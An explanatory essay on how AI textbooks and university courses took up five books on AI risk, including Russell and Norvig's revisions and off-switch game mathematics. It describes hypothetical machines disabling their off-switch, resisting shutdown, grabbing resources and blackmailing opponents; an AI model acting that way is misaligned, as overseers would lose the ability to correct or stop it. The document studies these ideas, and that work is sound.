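# How AI researchers and university courses took up the 2014–2020 books on AI risk

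## The books, their shared argument and the traces they could leave

Between 2014 and 2020, five authors published widely read books on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI): Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020). Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, and newspapers reviewed all five books. Academic AI researchers, who write the textbooks, teach the courses, referee the conference papers and supervise the doctorates, are a narrower audience. It is much less clear how many of them read any of the books, or what they did with them.

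Some of them now work in fields that the books describe. Alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to do what people want. It is part of AI safety research, which mainly aims to reduce risks from AI.

### The five books

Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) discusses AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every domain. His main claim is that building such an AI would by default end in catastrophe, so work on controlling it should start long before anyone can build it. He compares humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. The book is demanding, and Clegg (2014), reviewing it for a popular science site, doubted that many general readers would take to it, but wanted it to be required reading for philosophy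 undergraduates and for anyone trying to build an AI.

Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, wrote *The Precipice* for general readers and gave only part of one chapter to AI. The rest of the book covers asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to humanity's long-term future. Ord still ranks AI as the largest single risk. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from it in the next hundred years at about one in ten, compared with one in six for all causes together.

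Bostrom and Ord wrote from outside AI, but Russell is a professor of computer science at Berkeley and wrote the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig. He addresses *Human Compatible* to a general audience but also hopes to convince specialists "to rethink their fundamental assumptions". He most wants them to give up the assumption that a machine should pursue a fixed objective. His standing matters to uptake because specialists can dismiss a philosopher more easily than a colleague. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to bring probability into AI, set Russell apart from "outside alarmists and futurists" in an endorsement printed in the book.

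Tegmark is somewhere in between. He was an MIT physicist known for cosmology when he wrote *Life 3.0*, and his research group has since turned to machine learning. The book, also for general readers, covers topics from jobs and weapons to consciousness and the settlement of galaxies. The Publishers Weekly reviewer identified its focus as "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build smarter versions of themselves at an accelerating pace. Tegmark is less sure than Bostrom that things go badly by default. He describes a range of futures, some very good, and urges readers to decide which they want while they still have a say.

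Christian is a science writer, and *The Alignment Problem* is largely reportage based on interviews with researchers. Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* describes it as a history of progress on alignment up to 2020. He shows general readers that software already in use causes problems when it learns something other than what its designers intended, and that a research community has formed to solve this.

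### The argument they share

Russell's version is the easiest to follow because it starts from how AI researchers define their own task. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls this definition the standard model, in which people give a machine an objective, such as fetching a cup of coffee, and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it.

1. The robot chooses whatever it expects to bring the coffee most surely.
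2. Its objective leaves things out. Designers can write down everything that matters on a simulated Go board, but they cannot do so for a café. Nobody thought to mention the other customers.
3. Whatever the objective leaves out carries no weight in the robot's choice. If shoving past the queue gets the coffee sooner, the robot has a reason to shove and none to wait.
4. A more capable robot finds more plans of this kind, and more drastic ones. A clumsy robot stands in line because it has come up with nothing else.

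This is the value-misalignment argument: a capable system pursuing an objective that omits something people care about will produce outcomes they do not want. Greater competence makes matters worse, which is the reverse of what engineers usually expect. The argument does not require the machine to be conscious or hostile. (The AI Impacts surveys, which polled authors at leading AI venues, later put a version in Russell's own words to them.)

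Someone could try to switch the robot off, but on his lecture slides Russell has it reason that it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, and must therefore disable its off-switch. Russell explains in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that the robot has no wish to live and merely predicts that it will fail if someone turns it off. A machine for curing a disease or maximising a share price would reach the same conclusion, and would also find uses for more money and computing power. Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Bostrom's list of such means, as Brundage (2015) gives it in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, also includes keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking and perfecting one's technology.

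Bostrom argues, in what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily see that its goal was foolish. Russell gives the example that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

The off-switch is hard to fix. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, summarise work by Nate Soares and colleagues on a machine that assigns some utility to letting people press its shut-down button. If that utility is too low, the machine resists. If it is too high, the machine tries to get people to press the button. If the designers set the utility so that the machine is indifferent, it takes large risks and forces a shut-down in all but the best outcomes.

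Russell proposes instead to make the machine unsure what people want. In the formal model, called an assistance game, a machine must help a person whose preferences it does not fully know. Let *U* be the value to the person, unknown to the machine, of an action the machine is considering. Acting at once has an expected value of E[*U*], and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the machine proposes the action and leaves the off switch to a person who knows *U* and chooses sensibly, the action goes ahead only when *U* is positive, so the expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is never less than E[*U*] or 0, so the machine has no reason to disable the switch. The weak point is the assumption that the person chooses sensibly. Russell concedes that a machine that assumed perfect rationality might watch somebody lose at chess and conclude that the player wanted to lose.

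*Superintelligence* adds to the argument the premise that AI might improve suddenly and leave one system able to dominate the world. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, objects that intelligence is a bundle of many separate skills with "no one place to improve it". Burden and colleagues think the case for danger survives without this premise, since there are detailed scenarios in which people lose control even though progress is gradual. Ben Garfinkel challenges instrumental convergence in an objection reported in the same history. He points out that most ways of arranging an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, yet no manufacturer builds such a plane. The fact that most possible goals would make a machine grab resources therefore tells us little about the goals engineers will actually give it. How reassuring this is depends on whether weaker systems misbehave visibly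 first, giving designers time to correct them, which Burden and colleagues regard as unsettled. A researcher can therefore accept the value-misalignment argument and reject the sudden takeoff, or accept both and still doubt that anyone would build such a machine.

### What came before 2014

These ideas predate Bostrom's book. Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines.

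Two texts published in 2008 come much closer to the books. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, contains most of the case for instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid being harmed and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, warned in a book chapter that people overestimate how well they understand AI. A draft of the chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), existed by August 2006. Bostrom was one of the volume's two editors.

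Bostrom had also published some of his own ideas before *Superintelligence*. His story of a machine that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory dates from a 2003 paper, and he published the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 journal article. A researcher who mentions paperclips may therefore not have read the book.

It is unclear how many AI researchers had come across these earlier texts. Russell recalls that by 2010 many people had begun to worry about superhuman AI, but they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". Brundage, reviewing *Superintelligence* for the journal *Futures*, thought it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books that preceded it. On that account, Bostrom's contribution was to gather a scattered argument into one book from a university press, which may have been what sceptical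 academics needed.

### Five degrees of uptake

Uptake means any trace of a book in academic work. The traces differ a good deal in how much they prove.

| Degree | What counts | Evidence that bears on it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | A lecturer assigns the book, or a textbook author adopts its argument | Textbooks, course syllabi | Whether students read it, and whether the lecturer set it as a target |
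| Cited | A researcher refers to it in a paper | Citation counts, and the sentences around the citations | Whether the paper would differ without it |
| Known | A researcher recognises the book or its argument | Surveys and interviews | Where the researcher came across it |
| Agreed with | A researcher accepts some or all of the argument | Survey answers, statements by senior researchers | What did the persuading |
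| Acted on | A researcher changes topic, a funder pays for the work, or organisers give it a place at a conference | Accounts of how people entered the field, research centres and grants, conference programmes | Whether the same thing would have happened anyway |

A researcher can fit one row of the table without fitting the rows above it. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, mentions Bostrom's book but rejects the argument. Its author, an academic, credits a journalist's article on the news site Vox with leading them to Omohundro's paper. Conversely, a doctoral student might work on alignment because a supervisor does, without having read any of the five books.

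### Rival explanations

The books appeared during a period of rapid progress in AI, so a researcher who grew more worried over these years could have been reacting to that progress rather than to the books. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had begun to produce dramatic advances around 2011. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champions Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017, which some experts had not expected before 2097. GPT-3, a language model that could attempt a wide range of tasks from written instructions, came out in 2020, the same year as Ord's and Christian's books. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, between the second and third AI Impacts surveys. Burden and colleagues credit *Superintelligence* and deep learning jointly with drawing talent and money into the field, and say only that the book's publicity "may have contributed".

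Growth in the field also inflates citation and syllabus counts. Russell had 25 students in his Berkeley AI course in 1990 and more than 900 when he wrote *Human Compatible*. He wrote that investment in AI over the preceding five years exceeded that of the field's entire earlier history. A book could therefore collect more citations and appear in more syllabi each year while the share of researchers who cared about it stayed flat or fell.

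The effect of the books is even harder to separate from the effect of funding for safety work. Musk praised *Superintelligence* and then donated $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, of which $1.5 million was to go to a centre led by Bostrom. If the book prompted his donation, then the research he funded is an indirect effect of the book, even where the researchers had never read it and may simply have followed the funding. Others may have entered the field through technical agenda papers, which began to appear in the same years and turn a general worry about AI into a list of research problems.

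Research can also influence the books. Russell's centre at Berkeley, CHAI, described *Human Compatible* as exploring issues that the centre already researched (*Stuart Russell’s New Book Now Available on Amazon for Pre-Order*, 2019). Russell and his co-authors had published the first paper on assistance games in 2016, three years before the book. Christian was reporting on a field that already existed. The five books are also not independent of one another. Russell and Tegmark wrote an article on the risks of AI with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek in April 2014, and Russell later cited Bostrom's "detailed case" when promoting his own book.

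A comparison group of AI departments that saw AlphaGo and ChatGPT but never had the books would settle how much influence the books had. No such group exists, because all five books were on sale everywhere. The remaining evidence, people's recollections and the order of events, is weaker. People may give a famous book too much credit when they recall what changed their minds, but dates can at least rule out some influences. By 2013, Russell was convinced that superhuman AI was possibly the most important question facing humanity, and he presented his ideas publicly that November in a talk at a London art gallery. *Superintelligence* came out the following summer, so its publication cannot be what convinced him.

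## The standard AI textbook before and after the books

Russell and Norvig published the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook, in 2009. None of the five books had come out yet, so they could not have influenced any discussion of risk in it. The fourth edition came out in 2020, after three of the books and in the same year as Ord's and Christian's. The books' influence on this edition is harder to judge, because Russell had published one of them himself the year before.

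### What the third edition already contained

In the preface to the third edition, Russell and Norvig (2009) list the changes they thought most important, among them a rewritten introduction to machine learning and more on planning under uncertainty. The list doesn't include the dangers of AI, though the book discusses them. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, collected the passages. Russell and Norvig mention the singularity on page 12. On page 27 they raise the concern of guaranteeing that what researchers create is "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for AI designed from the start not to harm humans, and cite the 2008 texts by Yudkowsky and Omohundro.

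The main discussion is in section 26.3, on the ethics and risks of developing AI, which covers six risks. Five of them, such as unemployment and the loss of accountability, get a paragraph or two each. The sixth has the heading "The Success of AI might mean the end of the human race" and runs to three and a half pages, according to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the institute Yudkowsky founded.)

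Russell and Norvig give three ways in which an AI system could be more dangerous than ordinary software. It may misjudge the state of the world, like a missile defence system that detects a nonexistent attack and launches a counterattack. Its designers may give it the wrong utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes. For example, if the function tells the machine to minimise human suffering, its best plan is to kill everybody as soon as possible, because people find ways to suffer even in paradise. The third risk, which Russell and Norvig consider the most serious, is that the system may learn behaviour that nobody intended.

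That passage put the value-misalignment argument in the standard textbook five years before *Superintelligence*. The textbook also includes something close to instrumental convergence. Russell and Norvig cite Omohundro on the danger of an innocuous chess program and repeat Marvin Minsky's suggestion that a program for solving the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. In the preface, they thank Yudkowsky and Omohundro for helpful comments. The argument had evidently reached them through articles and personal contact rather than a bestselling book.

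Russell and Norvig offered no remedy of their own. They agreed with Yudkowsky that a fixed utility function would not do, since a powerful AI built in 1800 with the morals of its time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But they argued that a machine able to revise its values might notice that humans kill insects partly because insects have primitive brains, and apply the same reasoning to humans. They called the remaining challenge one of "mechanism design", meaning the design of a system of checks and balances under which AI systems evolve. One commenter on the LessWrong post was fairly sure that Yudkowsky had not described the challenge that way, and concluded that Russell and Norvig had either misunderstood him or disagreed without saying so.

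Many students may not have reached section 26.3, which starts on page 1034, in the second-to-last chapter. Russell and Norvig estimate in the preface that each of the 27 chapters needs about a week of lectures, and they expect a one-semester course to use only some of them. A lecturer could have skipped chapter 26 without losing any technical material.

### The fourth edition's break with the fixed objective

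In the preface to the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Russell and Norvig say that they no longer assume a fixed, known objective. They give their reasons a few pages into chapter 1, in a subsection called "Beneficial machines". The standard model, they write, has been a useful guide but is "probably not the right model in the long run".

Russell and Norvig start with a self-driving car. If its only objective is safety, it should stay in the garage, because every road carries some risk of injury. Somebody has to decide how much risk to accept in order to get anywhere, how far the car may annoy other drivers and how gently it should brake, and these questions are hard to settle in advance. Researchers who get the objective wrong in a laboratory can reset the system and try again, but they can't do that once it is out in the world. Even chess becomes a problem if the machine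 can reason about things beyond the board. It might blackmail its opponent, bribe spectators to make rustling noises or hijack extra computing power. Russell and Norvig stress that none of this would be insane, since it follows from making winning the only objective.

Section 1.5, on the risks and benefits of AI, most clearly reflects one of the five books. Russell and Norvig write that worries about superintelligence have spread with the advances in deep learning, the publication of "books such as *Superintelligence*" and public statements by Hawking, Gates, Musk and the astronomer Martin Rees. They also discuss what they call the gorilla problem, a comparison Bostrom had used, but draw a more hopeful conclusion than he does. They point out that people design AI, rather than receiving it in a black box from outer space. If machines did take control, they argue, the cause would be a design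 failure, which designers can try to understand beforehand.

The person who posted these passages on LessWrong in September 2020 noticed that Russell and Norvig had mostly reported what Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro thought in 2009, but were making the argument themselves in 2020.

They also added technical material. The fourth-edition section and page numbers below are from the global edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The US edition has the chapters in a different order.

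| Subject | Third edition | Fourth edition, global | Chapter in the US edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in the introduction | Brief mentions, pp. 12 and 27 | 1.1.5, and 1.5 (pp. 49–52) | 1 |
| Unknown preferences, including the off switch | No section | 15.7 (pp. 543–547) | 16 |
| Assistance games | No section | Part of chapter 17, on multiagent decisions | 18 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | No section | 23.6 (pp. 863–866) | 22 |
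| Ethics and risks | 26.3 (pp. 1034–1040) | 28.3 (pp. 1037–1056) | 27 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes a person's behaviour and infers which reward would explain it. Russell and Norvig warn of two difficulties. The human mind turns preferences into choices in a very complicated way, so it is hard to infer the preferences from the choices. People also may not have consistent preferences, either individually or as a group.

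In an assistance game, which Russell and his co-authors first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the machine are both players. Both score by the person's preferences, so the person gains by acting in a way the machine can interpret. Suppose someone who wants ten places laid at a table starts by slowly laying one in front of a robot. The robot will do better to treat this as a demonstration than to conclude that the person wanted only one place laid. In *Progress Report*, an account of his Berkeley centre's work, Russell (2020) lists a paper on this kind of teaching and four early experiments on assistance games with real people. The experiments confirmed that people are more complex than the simple models allow for.

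### The off-switch calculation

The simplest case has one proposed action and one decision about it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, analyses the choice already described between acting at once, switching off and asking a person first. Disabling the off switch counts as acting at once.

Russell gives a numerical example of this in *Human Compatible*, and Neth (2025) works through it in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. A digital assistant is considering whether to book its owner into an expensive hotel. It does not know the booking's value to her, *U*, and treats every value between −40 and +60 as equally likely.

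- If it books at once, the expected value is the midpoint of the range, 10.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it asks, she agrees whenever *U* is at least 0. That is 60% of the range, and the average value over that part is 30. In the other 40% of cases she refuses and the value is 0. The expected value of asking is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

Asking beats booking by 8. The gain comes entirely from her refusals, which save her an average loss of 20 in 40% of cases.

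The general result, given earlier, holds for any estimate, because the larger of *U* and 0 is never smaller than either:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the value of asking, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Asking is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to *U* being positive and some to its being negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Here, the owner's answer is information about whether *U* is positive or negative.

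A more confident assistant still asks, but it gains less by asking. Neth moves the range to between −10 and +90, so the assistant is 90% sure she will like the hotel. Booking is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

This assumes that the person chooses well. Neth supposes that, with some small probability *ε*, the person's answer is the opposite of what she prefers, perhaps because the assistant mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. The more confident the assistant is, the lower the error rate at which it does better not to ask. For the confident assistant, the value of asking becomes 40.5 − 41*ε*. This falls below 40 once *ε* passes about 1.2%, and the assistant then does better to book without asking. For the unsure assistant, the value is 18 − 26*ε*, so it would keep asking until about 31% of her answers were wrong.

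The machine may still have reason to hear the answer. In the game, a machine that asks must do what the person decides. If it could listen first and then decide for itself, listening would never leave it worse off, but with an error rate of 2% the confident assistant would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth calls this "cold comfort".

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew that the assumption was strong. They give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also work out when asking pays if the person is only roughly rational. Let the machine's belief about *U* be a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and let π(*U*) be the probability that the person allows the action. The advantage of asking over the best alternative is then

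Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*),

where *C* is the event that the person overrules the machine's own best guess. The first term is large when the machine is very unsure and the person's decisions follow *U* closely. The second is what the machine would expect to lose if people overruled it at random. The toddler's decisions hardly follow *U* at all, and the car is quite sure what it should do, so Δ is negative.

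In chapter 1 of the textbook, Russell and Norvig write that a machine has a positive incentive to let itself be switched off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". The toddler case shows that uncertainty is not enough, and a student who reads only the introduction gets the theorem without its main assumption.

A more damaging objection is that designers must still write down the machine's starting beliefs about what people want, even though the assistance game was meant to spare them from writing down the right objective. Suppose they give the hotel assistant a range from 10 to 90 when the owner loathes grand hotels. By the assistant's estimate, asking then has no possible benefit, and the slightest chance of a wrong answer makes it a loss. Neth, who cites papers by Smitha Milli and colleagues (2017) and Ryan Carey (2018) on machines with wrong models of people, thinks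 that getting the starting beliefs right is presumably as hard as getting the objective right. Russell does not dispute this weakness. In its 2020 report, his centre conceded that a machine that wrongly believes it has perfect knowledge of human preferences can still resist shutdown, and claimed only that the paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem.

Neth also doubts the other assumptions. The theorem on free information requires a machine that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real machines will at best approximate it. Designers might also prefer a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case. In either case, it can be rational for the machine to refuse free information, including information about what the person wants. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch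 Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, examines how far the result extends from one machine to many, which is still an open question.

The result is a proof about an idealised machine and an idealised person, so it would be a mistake to teach the problem as solved. But unlike the third edition, it gives students a piece of mathematics about AI risk that they can check, vary and criticise.

### How much of the book changed

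The fourth edition gives few pages to the control of AI. Sections 1.5, 15.7 and 23.6 fill about 10 of the roughly 1,055 pages before the appendices, just under 1%. The ethics section adds about 19 more, but only part of it concerns control of AI. Pearson (2021), the publisher, lists privacy, fairness and the future of work alongside "safe AI" among the subjects of the new sections. The count is slightly too low because it omits "Beneficial machines" and the passage on assistance games, which don't have their own lines in the contents list. The chapter on logical agents, at 43 pages, is longer than all these sections together. In the third edition, the ethics and risks section took up about six pages, and a section near the end called "What If AI Does Succeed?" took up another two.

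Most of the later chapters still assume a known objective, although Pearson advertises the book as having "AI ethics and safety" integrated throughout. Russell and Norvig acknowledge in section 1.5 that almost all AI research so far has used the standard model, and that almost all of the book's technical material therefore does too. They call this perhaps unfortunate, and describe what they can offer within the new framework as "some early results".

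For some subjects the old assumption does no harm. As Russell and Norvig point out, a chess program or a route finder comes with its objective built in. The chapters on decisions could also stay much as they were for a mathematical reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine with no way of learning more about its reward can replace all the rewards it thinks possible with their average without changing its behaviour. For example, if the hotel assistant can't ask, it books the hotel because the average is 10, and its uncertainty makes no difference. The uncertainty matters only when somebody can give the machine evidence. A thorough rewrite would therefore have meant adding a person to many problems that had only a machine and its surroundings in earlier editions, and in 2020 there was little research of that kind to draw on.

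### One author, two books

The changes in the fourth edition closely follow the argument of *Human Compatible*, but they can't simply be counted as the book's success in academic AI, because Russell wrote both and his centre described them as two parts of one effort. The 2020 report lists a general-audience book, a revised textbook edition, technical papers, keynote talks and documentary films under the heading "Promoting the new model", on the grounds that "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored". According to the report, one of the two main aims of *Human Compatible* was to begin converting the AI community to a new way of thinking, and the new edition of the textbook was meant to ensure that present and future students understood the importance of reducing the risks. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) repeats the list.

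The technical content of the new sections came from research papers rather than from either book. Russell and his colleagues published the material on assistance games and the off switch in 2016 and 2017, and according to the 2020 report, the fourth edition includes most of the technical material from the centre's papers. Andrew Ng and Russell had already set out inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Anca Dragan, a co-author of the off-switch paper, was one of the textbook's contributing writers. The fourth edition would probably have looked much the same if Russell had never written *Human Compatible*.

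The textbook is therefore evidence that one senior researcher changed his mind about how to define AI and could put the new definition in front of students. Norvig's co-authorship adds some weight, since he was a director of research at Google and had no stake in Russell's other book. The textbook is weak evidence that AI researchers in general had changed their minds. The fourth edition's treatment of *Superintelligence* shows only that Russell and Norvig knew the book and thought it had helped to spread worry about AI risk.

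Many students could have met the new definition. The 2009 preface mentions a list of over 1,000 schools that had used the textbook. MIRI gave the figure as 1,200 universities in 2013, the author's note in Russell's *Human Compatible* gives over 1,300, and the 2020 report gives almost 1,500 in 135 countries. The same report cites a 2016 survey in *Nature* that found the book the most widely adopted of about 80,000 computer science textbooks. These totals come mostly from the textbook's authors and publisher. The 2009 list included any school that had ever used the book, and a total of that kind can only rise. None of the figures separates the fourth edition from earlier ones or shows which chapters lecturers assign. Moving the argument from page 1034 to chapter 1 may have gained it more readers than all the new pages did, since most courses presumably start with chapter 1.

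The textbook has no fifth edition. Pearson (2024) listed the global edition with a new publication date in July 2024, but this is still the fourth edition. Students who buy the book in 2026 get an account of the alignment problem written before ChatGPT.

### Textbooks by other authors

If the books had changed the minds of textbook authors generally, similar revisions should appear in textbooks that Russell did not write. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook is a close comparison because it is also a general introduction to AI built around the idea of an agent, and they also revised it during these years. Their second edition discusses social and ethical consequences in a section of the closing chapter, *Retrospect and Prospect*, where they said they could only "skim the surface" of the issues.

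For the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) wrote a chapter on the social impact of AI and added a section on it to every other chapter. In one respect this goes further than Russell and Norvig, since a lecturer who teaches any chapter will come across the subject. But the subject is different from Russell and Norvig's. The sections cover beneficial applications and harmful effects of AI, and Poole and Mackworth say they added them because AI is increasingly used in society. Their preface doesn't propose a new definition of what AI is for or mention machines that are unsure of their objective. The additions look like a response to what AI was already doing in the world, which would explain them without any of the five books.

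Lecturers who want more than a few pages on safety can now use a textbook devoted to it, *Introduction to AI safety, ethics, and society* (Hendrycks, 2025). CRC Press published the book, and it is free to read under an open licence.

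## Courses that assign the books

A lecturer who wants to teach the dangers of AI can assign Russell and Norvig's textbook, one of the five books, research papers or some mixture. Syllabi show what lecturers chose, often week by week. In the syllabi discussed here, technical courses tend to assign papers and humanities courses tend to assign book chapters, though there are exceptions in both groups. The syllabi offer little evidence that papers on language models pushed the books aside after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

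### Two courses from 2018

Columbia and Stanford both ran computer science courses on AI safety in spring 2018, which makes them early examples.

DeChant (2018) made Bostrom's *Superintelligence* a required text in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy*, a course at Columbia University, and began the course with it. The book's 15 chapters take up four of the 27 class meetings scheduled before the final presentations. DeChant paired the first chapters with readings from two sceptics about runaway AI, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Ed Felten. After the spring break, students read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical agenda paper, and the first paper on assistance games. Students thus used Bostrom's book to discuss whether advanced AI would be dangerous, and the papers to learn what researchers might do about it.

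DeChant's students had to have taken an advanced course in AI or a related subject to enrol in Columbia University's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy*. He warned them to expect far more reading, writing and discussion than in most of the department's classes. The course's resource list included related courses on subjects such as fairness in machine learning and computational ethics, which suggests that there were few other safety courses to recommend.

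The Stanford course, *Seminar on AI Safety* (Sadigh, 2018), assigned no book. Students earned credit by attending six of its weekly talks. Most of the speakers discussed near-term engineering, such as self-driving cars and images altered to fool a classifier. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, came closest to the books, with a warning similar to the value-misalignment argument. He said AI could become extremely good at pursuing simple goals like profit or user engagement while people got no better at working out what they actually want.

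### Computer science since 2022

Daniel Brown began teaching a graduate-style research course on alignment at the University of Utah in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT's release. He required no textbook and gave students links to papers instead (Brown, 2022, *Human-AI Alignment*). When he taught the course again in autumn 2023, the reading list started with Russell and Norvig's chapter on Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of making choices over time. Students therefore used the textbook for its mathematics, not its passages on risk. The next weeks covered machines that imitate people, inverse reinforcement learning, training from human feedback and robots that assist people. Brown spent one class on existential risk, just before Thanksgiving, and assigned the paper *Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the off-switch paper, gave a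 guest lecture the following week.

The instructor of another graduate course on alignment, in winter 2024, promised research papers where possible and lectures on topics that nobody had yet organised for AI researchers. The instructor told students that the field had developed mostly outside the academic mainstream and that many of its founding ideas were scattered across the internet. The instructor probably did not think that any of the five books already introduced researchers to the field.

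Stanford has taught the subject in at least two more courses. CS120, on making AI safe, used mainly technical papers and offered guides for students who had never read one (Stanford University, 2024). The other course, *Aligning Superintelligence*, is in management science and engineering. Its instructors define superintelligence almost as Bostrom does, and ask why an operator couldn't just shut down an AI that misbehaved. But the public reading list consists of the instructors' own notes and four papers. Two of the papers, on assistance games and the off switch, are by Russell and his colleagues.

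In *AI Safety & Alignment* at Princeton, Henderson (2025) gave students long lists of papers to choose from each week. None of the five books appears in the lists up to mid-April. Of the 18 readings for the week on alignment, 11 date from 2022 or later, and the oldest is the 2016 paper on assistance games. In *AI Alignment* at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Niekum (2026) announced that "There will be no textbook". The schedule includes sessions on cooperation and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it), on AI risks and on deception.

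These courses also train students to do research, and lecturers grade them accordingly. Brown had students take roles such as peer reviewer or "hacker" when discussing a paper. In Henderson's debates, some students defended a paper and others attacked it, and the audience scored the paper before and after, as conference referees would. Niekum asked for a written critique of every reading, including how it differed from earlier work and a strength and a weakness of its method, argument or experiments. A chapter of *Superintelligence* has no experiments to criticise or code to reproduce. A lecturer who admires the book might still leave it off such a course, so its absence is weak evidence of the lecturer's opinion of it.

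### Philosophy, honours and law

A philosophy course made the fullest use of any of the books. In *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* at the University of Florida, Dorst (2021) made *Superintelligence* the only required text and spent eight of the 15 weeks on it. Students read every chapter except the eleventh. They first spent six weeks on the history of intelligence testing and on whether machines can think, with readings by Turing, John Searle and Daniel Dennett, and then used that material to evaluate Bostrom's argument. Dorst graded them on short papers and take-home essays.

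Taciuch (2023) still assigned the book at George Mason University after ChatGPT's release. The course, *Honors 360*, introduced ChatGPT in the first week of the spring term and then covered all 15 chapters of the book over seven teaching weeks. It then turned to consciousness, with a paper by David Chalmers and a book by Susan Schneider.

A philosophy course at Queens College in New York drew on three of the five books in autumn 2023. Its instructor published the plan as *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* (2023), and expected students who knew nothing about how AI works. They read short extracts:

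- 16 pages of *Superintelligence* in the opening week on the foundations of AI, and later a reading called "Paths to Superintelligence", which is the title of the book's second chapter
- seven pages of *The Precipice* for a week on what is at stake
- 13 pages of *Human Compatible* for a week on risks, and later its chapter on the misuse of AI

The first extract comes from Bostrom's chapter on the history and current state of AI, so students can read it without reaching his argument about danger. Although the course assigned an unusual number of the books, it still relied heavily on articles. The instructor mostly used them to teach instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis, assigning Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* and Bostrom's 2012 paper, among others. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was the only required reading for the week on technical alignment.

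Other lecturers in the humanities ignored the books. In *Philosophy of AI*, a graduate seminar at Columbia, Vogt (2024) devoted the first four weeks to alignment but assigned none of the five. She started from a problem in moral philosophy: people disagree about values, so somebody must decide which values an AI should have. Her students read John Rawls, John Stuart Mill, recent work on virtue ethics and the ethics of care, and a few papers on AI. Many of these readings are book chapters, which fits the expected preference for chapters.

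Assigned reading in law looks more like that in computer science. The required readings in Open Casebook's *Threat 1*, a chapter of teaching materials on losing control of AI, are research papers, articles and posts, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. The chapter includes none of the five books, but the compilers recommend a newspaper review of one of them, *Human Compatible*, as a quick and easy read.

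Russell fared a little better in MIT's *Safeguarding the Future* (2024), a course on threats to humanity's future. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and the journalist Michael Specter put *Human Compatible* on the recommended list for the week on AI. The required readings were six posts and articles, by writers including Christiano and the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein. A whole book would have been a lot to read in one week of a course that also covered pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change.

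### Reading groups outside degree programmes

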